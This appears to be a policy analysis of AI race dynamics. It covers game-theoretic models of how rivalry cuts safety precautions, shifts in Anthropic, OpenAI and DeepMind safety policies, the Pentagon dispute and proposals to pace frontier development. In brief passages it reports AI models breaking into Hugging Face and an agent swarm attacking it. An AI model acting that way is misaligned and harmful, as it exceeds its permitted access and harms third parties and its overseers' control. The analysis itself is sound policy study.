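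Running these models requires only a modest amount of hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. If each were compressed to four bits, or half a byte, the model would take up 1.4 terabytes, which fits in the memory of 18 older Nvidia chips with 80 gigabytes each. Running it would require some additional memory for working space, and a few dozen chips would serve only a limited number of users. Smuggling a few servers into North Korea is much easier than equipping a data centre there to train such a model.

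The supply of free models could shrink. Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax-M4* lists China's joint best model as proprietary, and Alibaba's strongest model is proprietary too. If other Chinese companies also keep their best models proprietary, Russia and North Korea would fall further behind unless Beijing shared models with them privately. Both countries would keep the models they had already downloaded.

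| State | Distance from the frontier | What it can do today | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | About six to nine months on released models; far behind in computing power | Train strong general models, use AI in cyber operations, and build robots and drones in large numbers | Medium: many tests exist, but they disagree |
| Russia | Unknown for its own models; at best about four to seven months in hacking, with downloaded ones | Field cheap drones that steer themselves and sometimes choose targets | High for the drones, low for the models |
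| North Korea | No known general-purpose model; the same downloaded ones if it has the chips | Use foreign models for job fraud and hacking | High for the fraud, low for everything else |

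## Working out how a race lowers investment in safety

China's best released AI models are roughly six to nine months behind America's. Economists and philosophers have built several mathematical models of how a rival at a distance like this affects a developer's caution. These mathematical models contain no data about real disasters, but they are useful because they state many of the assumptions behind the argument against Western constraints, which people who make that argument seldom spell out.

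### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes one of the simplest models of such a race. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works as intended with probability s, the winning team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster that hits everyone.

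If the winning team succeeds, it gets 1 and the losing team gets 1 − e, where e is "enmity", or how much a team dislikes the other team winning. If there is a disaster, both teams get 0. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers the rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that both teams know each other's capability and that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ. Overtaking is therefore worth just under s − Δ to the second team, while staying behind is worth s(1 − e). It gains by overtaking if

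s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses the smaller of 1 and Δ/e. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0% |

In the first row, the leader's safety is 0.5. The second team would have to lower its safety to 0.2 to draw level, and doing so would be worth 0.2. Staying behind is also worth 0.2 (0.5 × 0.4), so the second team has no reason to overtake. If the leader raised its safety to 0.7, overtaking would be worth almost 0.4 and staying behind only 0.28, so the second team would overtake.

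The second team never wins in this example, but the winner's AI still has a 50% chance of causing a disaster. The leader cuts its precautions because of what the other team could do.

### When it is safer not to know

In the same model, more information can make a race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that ability matters more than cutting corners. Their formulas give these risks for two teams:

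| Case | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| High enmity (e = 1, μ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Lower enmity, ability matters less (e = 0.5, μ = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In both rows, the race is safest when neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks when it is weak, but a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When the teams also know each other's capability, the leader takes risks whenever the rival is close, even if both are very capable. This makes full information the most dangerous case in the first row. In the second row, nearly every team is weak enough to take large risks, and full information helps because some leaders learn that they are far enough ahead to be careful.

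*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model. The team with the higher score is no longer certain to win. It wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−mk)), where k is the gap between the scores and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. With a gap of 0.1, the team in front wins 62% of the time if m is 5 and 99% of the time if m is 50. As m grows without limit, the formula for the leader's safety becomes the one derived above.

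Luck usually makes the race safer, because cutting corners gives a team less of an advantage. It also affects whether sharing information adds risk. In a simulation with enmity at 0.9, letting both teams know everything was riskier than private knowledge only when luck mattered a great deal (m above about 6). Governments that want to publish their laboratories' progress would therefore need to know how much luck still matters in the race, and nobody has measured that for AI.

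One of the paper's historical examples is the missile gap. Khrushchev meant his boasts to persuade the Americans that they could not catch up, but they responded by building more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. This only loosely fits the case in which a team takes risks because it thinks it is weak, since building many missiles is not the same as building them carelessly.

### Competing laboratories and a shared danger

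*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories in one country during the "takeoff", the period from when AI can automate machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to use for making its AI more capable. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of all three. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower laboratory is better prepared when it reaches each level of capability.

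In the model, three laboratories acting as one would accept a month's delay if it lowered the cumulative hazard (roughly, the monthly risks added together) by at least 0.25%, because their only cost is getting paid a month later. A racing laboratory would require a reduction of about 8.3%, for two reasons.

Each laboratory imposes a hazard on the others but counts only its own third of the damage, so it requires three times as large a reduction in danger, or 0.75%. Competition for the prize of market leadership raises this threshold further. A month's head start improves a laboratory's odds against each rival by about 7.5%. With two rivals and a prize that makes up half the industry's value, this adds 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or 7.5%, to the required reduction.

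| Case | Risk of catastrophe when racing | Risk under a common rule |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 6% |
| Common rule may add at most 12 months | 75% | 47% |
| Every laboratory must spend 25% of its computing power on safety, up from 5% | 54% | 4% |
| Baseline danger set to 25% | 25% | 4% |

In the baseline, takeoff lasts 18 months when the laboratories race and 69 months under the common rule. Gan takes the 75% and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, so they are inputs rather than findings. Gan also assumes that racing laboratories put half their computing power into capability research, and sets the strength of the contest to produce that share. The 69 months and the 6% are the model's own results, but they are also only illustrative.

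The common rule also cuts the share of computing power spent on capability research from 50% to 0.06%, nearly halting it. The rule works so well because the model assumes that a year of safety research removes about 64% of the danger at every later level of capability. If the laboratories learned nothing from safety research, slowing down would raise the risk, because they would spend longer running dangerous models. Anyone who uses this model to argue for delay therefore needs evidence that safety research done during the delay would reduce the danger.

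The third row of the table shows how a race can reduce the benefit of investing in safety. When five times the share of computing power goes to safety, the laboratories feel safer and race harder, so the risk falls only from 75% to 54%.

Much of the risk comes from the contest. If a lottery awarded the prize regardless of speed, the risk would fall to 12%. If the contest remained but each laboratory took into account all the hazard that its own research creates, the risk would be 33%. If one of the three laboratories slowed to the common rule's pace, the other two would slow only part of the way, and the risk would still be 57%.

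Gan models agreements between countries separately, but this model has no foreign rivals, so its laboratories could all adopt a common rule without losing ground to anyone. Opponents of Western constraints say Western laboratories cannot do that.

### When danger stops a race

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds conditions under which companies or states would slow down by themselves once a race becomes dangerous enough. In its model, two firms watch each other and can change speed at any time, between 0 and 1. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, below 1. There is no risk while the leading firm's capability stays within what safety can handle. Beyond that point, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good.

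A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at the smaller rate β. By racing instead of keeping pace with safety, a firm gains an extra 1 − g of capability per unit of time. If both race, each firm's profit grows faster by (1 − g)(α − β). A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up more, (1 − g)α. These two amounts are the cutoffs for the hazard, the rate at which racing brings on a disaster.

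In one of the paper's examples, g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, the danger is too small to deter either firm, and pacing cannot last. Between 0.5 and 1, both firms would be better off pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to. Above 1, a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival keeps racing, so a permanent race by both firms is no longer stable. But if capability is already far beyond what safety can handle, the leader keeps racing because safety would take too long to catch up.

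Hidden capabilities make pacing harder. If rivals see a model only when its developer deploys it, a firm can race in secret until then. With g at 0.5, a six-month delay before rivals see the model lets the firm build a lead worth three months of full-speed work before the other firm can respond. In the middle range of danger, pacing therefore lasts only if the delay is short enough. Below that range it fails at any delay, and if the danger is high enough it lasts at any delay. The delay was six weeks for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and evaluators placed inside companies could shorten such delays. Fudenberg and Koh's analysis is about firms, but they think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

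Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much gloomier conclusion. Let π be the chance that an advanced AI is safe, V its value, D the damage if it is not, I the cost of deploying it, and S the share of the value that goes to the follower. The two payoffs are

leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The damage from a disaster is included in the payoffs for both leading and following, so it cancels out when a player compares the two. Each player therefore wants to lead whenever (1 − 2S)πV exceeds I, however terrible the disaster would be.

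The two papers differ on whether one player's restraint makes anyone safer. In Tan's model, if one player holds back, its rival deploys at the same moment and with the same risk, so waiting achieves nothing. In the other model, the danger depends on the leader's capability, so a leader that slows down reduces the danger as long as its rival is still behind. The second model seems closer to reality for now, because the United States leads by several months and has far more computing power. Tan's would fit better if two countries were level and both about to deploy.

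Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) examines how trust affects a race between firms that cannot restart once they have stopped. If each has little trust that the other is rational, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the firms may either stop at once or race to disaster. Calling a rival reckless could therefore do harm if it destroys trust that the rival deserved.

### What happens when an assumption fails

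Most of these results depend on three assumptions: precautions cost speed, the winner takes most of the value, and everyone shares the disaster.

Some precautions do not slow a developer down. Suppose that complete safety in the first model lowers a developer's score by t points instead of 1. By the same steps, the leader's safety is then the smaller of 1 and Δ/(te). With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, halving t from 1 to 0.5 raises the leader's safety from 0.5 to 1 and removes the risk, as doubling the lead would. If precautions do not lower the score at all, the leader takes all of them, however close the rival is. A ban on one type of weapon comes close to this case.

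The race also becomes less intense when the winner gains less. With the lead still at 0.3, reducing enmity from 0.6 to 0.3 removes the risk entirely. In Tan's model, the reason to deploy first disappears when the follower gets half the value. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, also lets the size of the winner's advantage vary instead of fixing it at the maximum. By contrast, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that when the market is large enough, firms race even though they expect reaching the goal to leave them worse off.

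So far, being first in AI has brought an advantage that lasts months, even in hacking. That could change if AI takes over most AI research and a lead starts to grow by itself. People who expect this have a better reason to fear losing the race than people who expect rivals to keep copying each other.

Publishing discoveries would also reduce the reward for winning the race. In Gan's model, laboratories that immediately published every advance in capability would slow to the same pace as under the common rule, because none could get ahead. Open-weight releases fall well short of this, since companies publish finished models late and keep much of their research private.

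The effect of the third assumption depends on who is spared when a project fails. Suppose that a failed project ruins only its owner and that the other team then succeeds. The second team now has more reason to stay behind, because the leader might fail. Staying behind is worth s(1 − e) + (1 − s) to the second team, and overtaking is better only if s exceeds (1 + Δ)/(1 + e). With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, the leader can keep a safety level of 0.81 without giving the second team reason to overtake, so the risk falls from 50% to 19%.

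If a disaster would harm only outsiders, the developer has no selfish reason to take precautions. This describes some kinds of misuse quite well. For example, a company that releases a model without good safeguards may lose nothing when criminals use it to attack a hospital in another country. The incentive to take precautions would then have to come from liability or regulation.

### How close a reckless rival has to be

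The rules of the first model also determine what happens when a rival takes no precautions at all, a case not covered so far. Such a rival's score equals its full capability, so the leader stays ahead only if its own safety level is below its lead, Δ. If the rival wins, disaster is certain, so the leader sets its safety level at the smaller of 1 and Δ, regardless of enmity. With a lead of 0.3, the risk is 70%, compared with 50% against an ordinary rival with enmity of 0.6. With a lead of 1 or more, the reckless rival cannot win and has no effect on the leader's safety level.

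A lead of 1 in this model equals the speed a team would gain by dropping every precaution. Applying the model to China therefore means dividing the American lead in months by the number of months that complete precautions would add. Nobody knows how many months that is, so the table shows results for three possible values, using a lead of six to nine months.

| Months that complete precautions cost | Lead in the model's units | Risk against an ordinary rival (e = 0.6) | Risk against a rival believed to take no precautions |
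|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 to 1.5 | 0% | 0% |
| 12 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 17% to 0% | 50% to 25% |
| 24 | 0.25 to 0.38 | 58% to 38% | 75% to 63% |

These percentages show that a rival's recklessness matters only if precautions take longer than the leader's head start, though they are not forecasts. China is close enough that this could happen, but the last column overstates the problem because Chinese developers take some precautions. The head start may also matter more than its length in months suggests if Chinese laboratories depend on American models.

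A false belief about a rival can do as much damage as a true one. A leader that is 0.3 ahead and wrongly thinks its rival takes no precautions will run a 70% risk when a 50% risk would have been enough to win. Underestimating its lead causes a similar mistake. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

Tan's model adds a moral reason to race. If a developer thinks its own AI is more likely to be safe than its rival's, it gains an extra D(π_self − π_rival) from being first, where D is the loss from a disaster and π is the developer's estimate of the chance that each AI is safe. Suppose the prize is worth 1, a disaster is a loss of 5, and the developer puts its own chance of safety at 80% and its rival's at 60%. The extra gain is then 5 × 0.2, or 1, as much as the prize. Among developers that think they are safer, those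 that fear a disaster most therefore have the strongest reason to hurry. Amodei's warning about Chinese projects follows this reasoning, though he also pleads for a slowdown. Two rivals can both reason this way, even though at most one of them can be right that it is the safer one.

Emery-Xu and colleagues apply a similar argument to governments. They expect a democracy to take fewer precautions against an autocracy that cuts corners than against another democracy. But they assume autocracies mind disasters less, partly because democracies tend to take more care to avoid casualties in war. The evidence that this is true of China is mixed, since the Chinese government seems to worry about losing control of AI.

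Russia and North Korea are too far behind for any of this to justify weaker precautions on frontier models in the West. They could drop every safeguard and still not build the best model first. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), which uses a related model, concludes that a laggard with little capability does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Russia's drones do not fit these race models well. A drone that hits the wrong people in Kharkiv does not harm Moscow, so the disaster isn't shared, and no single drone wins a lasting advantage over everyone else.

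Real people may also gamble when, according to the models, they should give up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that human players who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game of this type, in which unsafe development moves a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 and the resulting setback can hit only whoever is ahead. Under those rules, a player who is behind risks little by gambling, so the behaviour may not carry over to a disaster that everyone shares.

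A rival that cannot win might still cause a disaster, but in the first model only the winner's AI can do harm. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this assumption and find that both sides then take fewer precautions, because each controls only part of the danger. A Chinese laboratory nine months behind could lose control of a model whatever American companies do, and if those companies cut their own precautions in response, they would be more likely to lose control of one too.

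## How rivalry has changed what safety-focused developers do

The race models predict that a developer will take fewer precautions when a less careful rival is close behind. Since early 2025 the leading American companies have rewritten their safety policies, taken on more military work and begun asking for a slowdown, so the prediction can now be compared with what developers have done. The pressure on them may have come from foreign states, other American companies or their own government. These sources are easy to confuse, partly because a company worried about an American competitor sounds more public-spirited if it talks about China.

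### Safety policies with a clause about rivals

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, which set out the safeguards that each level of dangerous capability would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that promise. One executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. An appendix now ties the company's promises to what its competitors do. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from 8 July, the appendix applies mainly to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of the company's researchers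 or double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it does |
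| One competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| The race is close and at least one competitor is careless | Nothing specific, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

The appendix has no entry for the last situation, which falls under a general statement that Anthropic may also pause in other cases. Yet this is the situation that the race models describe and that people who worry about China have in mind. The policy names no country, but a single Chinese laboratory that came close to such a model without showing that it was safe would release Anthropic from the second promise.

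Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change: its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate in Washington had turned against regulation, and no company could meet some of the higher requirements alone. For example, a RAND report on protecting model weights describes its highest security standard as "currently not possible". None of these reasons is about China, and only the third partly concerns other companies' actions.

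Anthropic argues in the policy that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It also admits that this "has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore gave up its promise because of what competitors might do, much as the leader in the simplest race model cuts its precautions because of a rival that never overtakes it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks the company has basically given up on hard commitments, but credits it with admitting this openly before it had to break one.

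OpenAI added a clause about rivals to its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. Section 4.3 allows the company to lower its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also announce the change publicly, stay more protective than the other developer, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause immediately drew criticism.

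These conditions are stricter than Anthropic's, because OpenAI needs proof of something a rival has already done. But the last condition sets OpenAI's minimum safeguards relative to those of the most careless developer, so it guarantees little if that developer has almost none. OpenAI is not publicly known to have used the clause. It was still applying the framework on 1 September 2026, when it said in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model required stronger safeguards. It was rewriting the framework at the time, though, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so the clause may not survive in its present form.

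Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has had a similar condition since February 2025. The company argues that some safeguards do little for society unless all the relevant developers use them, and says its adoption of the framework may depend on whether others adopt something similar. Like the other two, the condition refers to developers in general, not to a foreign state.

### Military work and the Pentagon dispute

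Companies have named foreign rivals much more openly when explaining their military work. On 4 February 2025 Google dropped its 2018 pledge not to develop AI for weapons. Senior executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika cited global competition for leadership in AI and wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development". OpenAI had removed a general ban on military uses from its rules in January 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

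In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic came under pressure from its own government. The January 2026 strategy memo also told officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. Anthropic accepted most military uses but insisted that the Pentagon not use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. On 24 February Defense Secretary Hegseth gave Amodei three days to drop both limits. He threatened that if Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk or force it to comply under the Korean War-era Defense Production Act.

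Amodei refused on 26 February, arguing that current models are not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain label. Within hours OpenAI had an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI said the agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force.

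Anthropic sued in March, and on 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, made under a different law. Together, the rulings left Anthropic excluded from Pentagon contracts but free to work for other agencies. Both were interim, and neither settled whether a supplier may impose limits that the law does not.

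Anthropic's new safety policy was probably not a concession to the Pentagon, although it took effect on the day of Hegseth's ultimatum. The policy does not cover the disputed contract terms, and the company gave up a large customer that week to keep its two limits. Both sides cited the threat from foreign rivals, but that threat did not determine which limits an American company should accept. The Pentagon wanted to move faster than China, while Amodei defended most military uses of AI as a way for democracies to defeat autocratic adversaries.

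### Calls for everyone to slow down

In 2026 the companies also began to ask for restraint, usually on the condition that it applied to everyone. On 4 June Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that the company had reportedly filed for a stock market listing days earlier. A leading company would benefit commercially if everyone paused, but this doesn't show that Anthropic's concern was insincere.

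In July employees of the leading companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", urging Washington to support an international framework that could slow AI development. More than 1,200 had signed by the end of the month, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The signatories said that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", which is mostly competition between their own employers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the letter's wording.

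OpenAI then slowed down alone, despite competitive pressure. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after its models broke into Hugging Face. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) specifies that the pause covered the company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a late stage of training. OpenAI had the same competitors in August as in June, but its view of the danger had changed. This fits Fudenberg and Koh's result that a firm may slow down by itself once racing looks dangerous enough.

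In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for pacing: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face incident could have been catastrophic with more capable models. His plan had three steps:

1. Every frontier company admits embedded outside evaluators.
2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law gets in the way.
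3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which would slow it down the least. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that even this would achieve little without the force of law. He writes that bank supervisors can work inside banks because the government requires it. Evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill, and may hope for a job there, are in his view more like the accountants who approved Enron's books. He also thinks that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic.

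The second step soon met a legal obstacle. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Even if it fails, the suit gives company lawyers a reason, unrelated to China, to advise against agreeing with competitors on the pace of development.

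On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. Each company that trains frontier models should monitor them for dangerous abilities and misbehaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee all this.

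The Accord does not limit how fast companies can develop AI, and Gan finds that it does not slow the race. It also creates no legal duties, although Trump called it morally binding. Its main value may be that the companies agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. This gives them a forum backed by the president, though presumably no protection from antitrust law.

### Why a six-week delay buys two or three days

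On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model acquires most of its general knowledge. The company wanted at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that there had been no specific incident. In what it calls an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research that makes later models more capable.

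Amodei called a six-week pause in pretraining "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in full in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). But the AI Futures Project estimated that the pause would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher (2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

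The estimate is so low because Anthropic delayed one training run, not its research. Its staff can still look for better methods, run experiments and improve existing models, with help from its current AI models. They only go without the extra help that the new model would have given during those six weeks. If the new model made research 6% faster than the current one does (an invented figure), a 42-day delay would set research back by about 2.5 days.

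A waiting period has more effect because it applies to each new model, including those that arrive when AI is doing most of the research. The table gives the project's estimates for several measures.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
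| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months, and 3.5 to 5 months |
| Cap of 15% on the computing power used for capability research | About a year for the "intelligence explosion" |

The last estimate comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the project's model to calculate that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They give the same explanation, that research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. All these figures depend on one group's model of how AI will speed up AI research, and the ranking of the measures is more believable than the exact numbers.

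Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Neither of Anthropic's measures comes close to that. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares them to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres per hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had simply reached a natural gap between training runs. Outsiders can't tell, but the embedded evaluators might be able to.

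If the low estimate is right and the delay sets progress back by only two or three days, it shortens Anthropic's lead over China by about the same amount. But a product that reaches customers six weeks late could still lose sales to OpenAI or Google. The sacrifice is therefore mostly commercial, and most of the companies that gain from it are American.

### What a careful developer stands to lose

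The most obvious risk for a safety-focused developer that slows down is that a less careful company takes its place. Anthropic has said, in a statement quoted in a commentary on Amodei's September essay, that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that is missing. This is a good reason not to expect one company's pause to make AI safe. It is a weaker argument against a short delay, because a company several months ahead can lose a few days and still lead.

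The developer could also lose influence over the rest of the industry. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety policies within months of its own, and that the principles behind them informed laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but the dates are consistent with its account. The same influence could also weaken safety commitments, because competitors come under less pressure to promise a pause when a company known for caution drops its own promise.

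Theft is a third danger of success, because the best model is also the one most worth stealing. A rival that copied the weights could close most of the gap at once, so delay can protect a lead as well as shorten it. Suppose that Anthropic is six months, or 182 days, ahead of China and that a theft would erase the whole lead. A delay that shortened the lead by three days would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of theft by about 1.6 percentage points (3 divided by 182). If the delay shortened the lead by the full six weeks, it would need to lower the chance by about 23 points.

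Finally, a developer may start using rivals as an excuse. Commercial pressure would exist even if China had no AI industry, and an executive who wants to release a model early can nearly always point to someone less careful. A claim about rivals deserves more trust when the company names the rival, shows what it did, and says when the stricter rule would return. OpenAI's clause meets the second of these conditions on paper. Anthropic is candid that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in and will have to use its judgment, but this leaves plenty of room for motivated reasoning.

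### Whether a careful company makes the race faster

Critics of Anthropic make the more basic objection that a company building frontier models to make them safe pushes everyone else to build faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic runs two races, one to superintelligence and one to higher safety standards, and draws other companies into both. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate.

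Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, concedes part of this. He writes that being ahead "also accelerates the field" and that Anthropic has handled the tension imperfectly. But he argues that powerful AI would arrive without Anthropic, because many organisations can build it, and that the company can raise standards by example. For instance, he says, job candidates who choose Anthropic for a safety practice tell the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in it. He adds that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission, and that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

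The disagreement depends on whether the benefit of making a careful leader more likely outweighs the harm from extra competition. As an invented example, suppose the arrival of superintelligence has an 80% chance of going well if a careful company leads and a 60% chance if another does, and that Anthropic's participation raises the chance of a careful leader by 30 percentage points. Participation then raises the probability of a good outcome by 0.3 × 20, or 6 points. But if the extra competition leaves everyone less time for safety work and lowers both probabilities by 10 points, the overall effect is a loss of 4 points.

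Nobody has measured either effect, and Anthropic is poorly placed to judge them impartially. The foreign threat does little to settle the question, because a faster American frontier may speed up China's developers too. Amodei also notes that a company can raise standards without being in the lead, though less powerfully. If so, Anthropic could keep much of its good influence from second place, and the case for being first depends on the additional influence it would gain by leading.

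## Weighing safety requirements when rivals may not have them

A developer that slows down alone can lose customers to an American competitor. A safety requirement avoids that problem because it applies to every developer in the country. But the case against requirements starts with the fact that they don't apply to a laboratory in Hangzhou or to the PLA.

### The case that Bessent, Trump and Johnson made

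In early September 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent said that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins the AI race (ChinaTechNews, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). On 13 September, the day after Amodei called for pacing, President Trump told reporters he wanted to keep America's lead "because whoever wins AI wins". He also thought winning would help to deal with the technology's risks (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). Two days later, House Speaker Mike Johnson ruled out a moratorium because "we will lose our edge to China" (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026).

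Their combined argument is roughly that tests take staff, computing power and time, so a rival that skips them moves ahead. If AI then helps to build better AI, a small lead could grow until the leader has weapons that nobody else can match. A country can recover from most accidents, but it may never recover from domination by a hostile state. On this argument, it should accept some extra risk from its own AI to keep that state from getting ahead.

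This argument is serious, but it compares two harms and leaves out how likely each one is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a requirement lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2 percentage points. If a lasting Chinese lead would be half as bad as the catastrophe, the requirement is worth having unless it raises the chance of such a lead by more than 4 points. If the lead would be just as bad, the limit is 2 points. Even someone who takes Bessent literally has to estimate how much a particular rule would help China. His warning was about China managing to "pull away from us", which is much more than gaining a few weeks.

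Trump, Bessent and Johnson do not reject safety measures altogether. Trump accepted that AI needs some regulation, without saying what kind. The next day he said the only guardrail needed was "a strong and smart president", according to Chitwood's *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart President'* (2026). International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026) reports that Bessent criticised "alarmism" in October but conceded that safe development was desirable. Johnson said that companies should slow down if they want to. But a voluntary slowdown delays development as much as a regulatory one of the same length, so if Johnson is right about China, the objection applies to both.

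### Slowing by no more than the lead

Amodei shares Bessent's fear but still wants to slow AI development. According to Bauschard's summary of his position, democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies are ahead of projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party.

Amodei also explains why he would slow down now. He argues that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about how powerful AI goes wrong, whereas they can learn this from today's models. He also worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

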